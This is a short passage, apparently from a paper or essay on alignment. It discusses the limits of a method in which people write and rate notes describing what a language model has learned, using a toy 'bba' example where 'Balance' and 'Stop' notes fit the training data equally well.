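The method assumes that people can put the relevant knowledge into words and judge it, but much of what a language model has learned may be too detailed for that. Notes that covered it could be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need help from other AI systems, and the result would then depend on how those systems answer unfamiliar questions. A search for highly rated notes may also find persuasive but false ones, especially where the error can't be detected from the training data. For "bba", notes that describe Balance and notes that describe Stop predict the training strings equally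 well, so people have to judge which is more plausible. They may disagree, just as Mészáros and colleagues' volunteers did not always balance the letters, so the result could depend on whom the developer asks.
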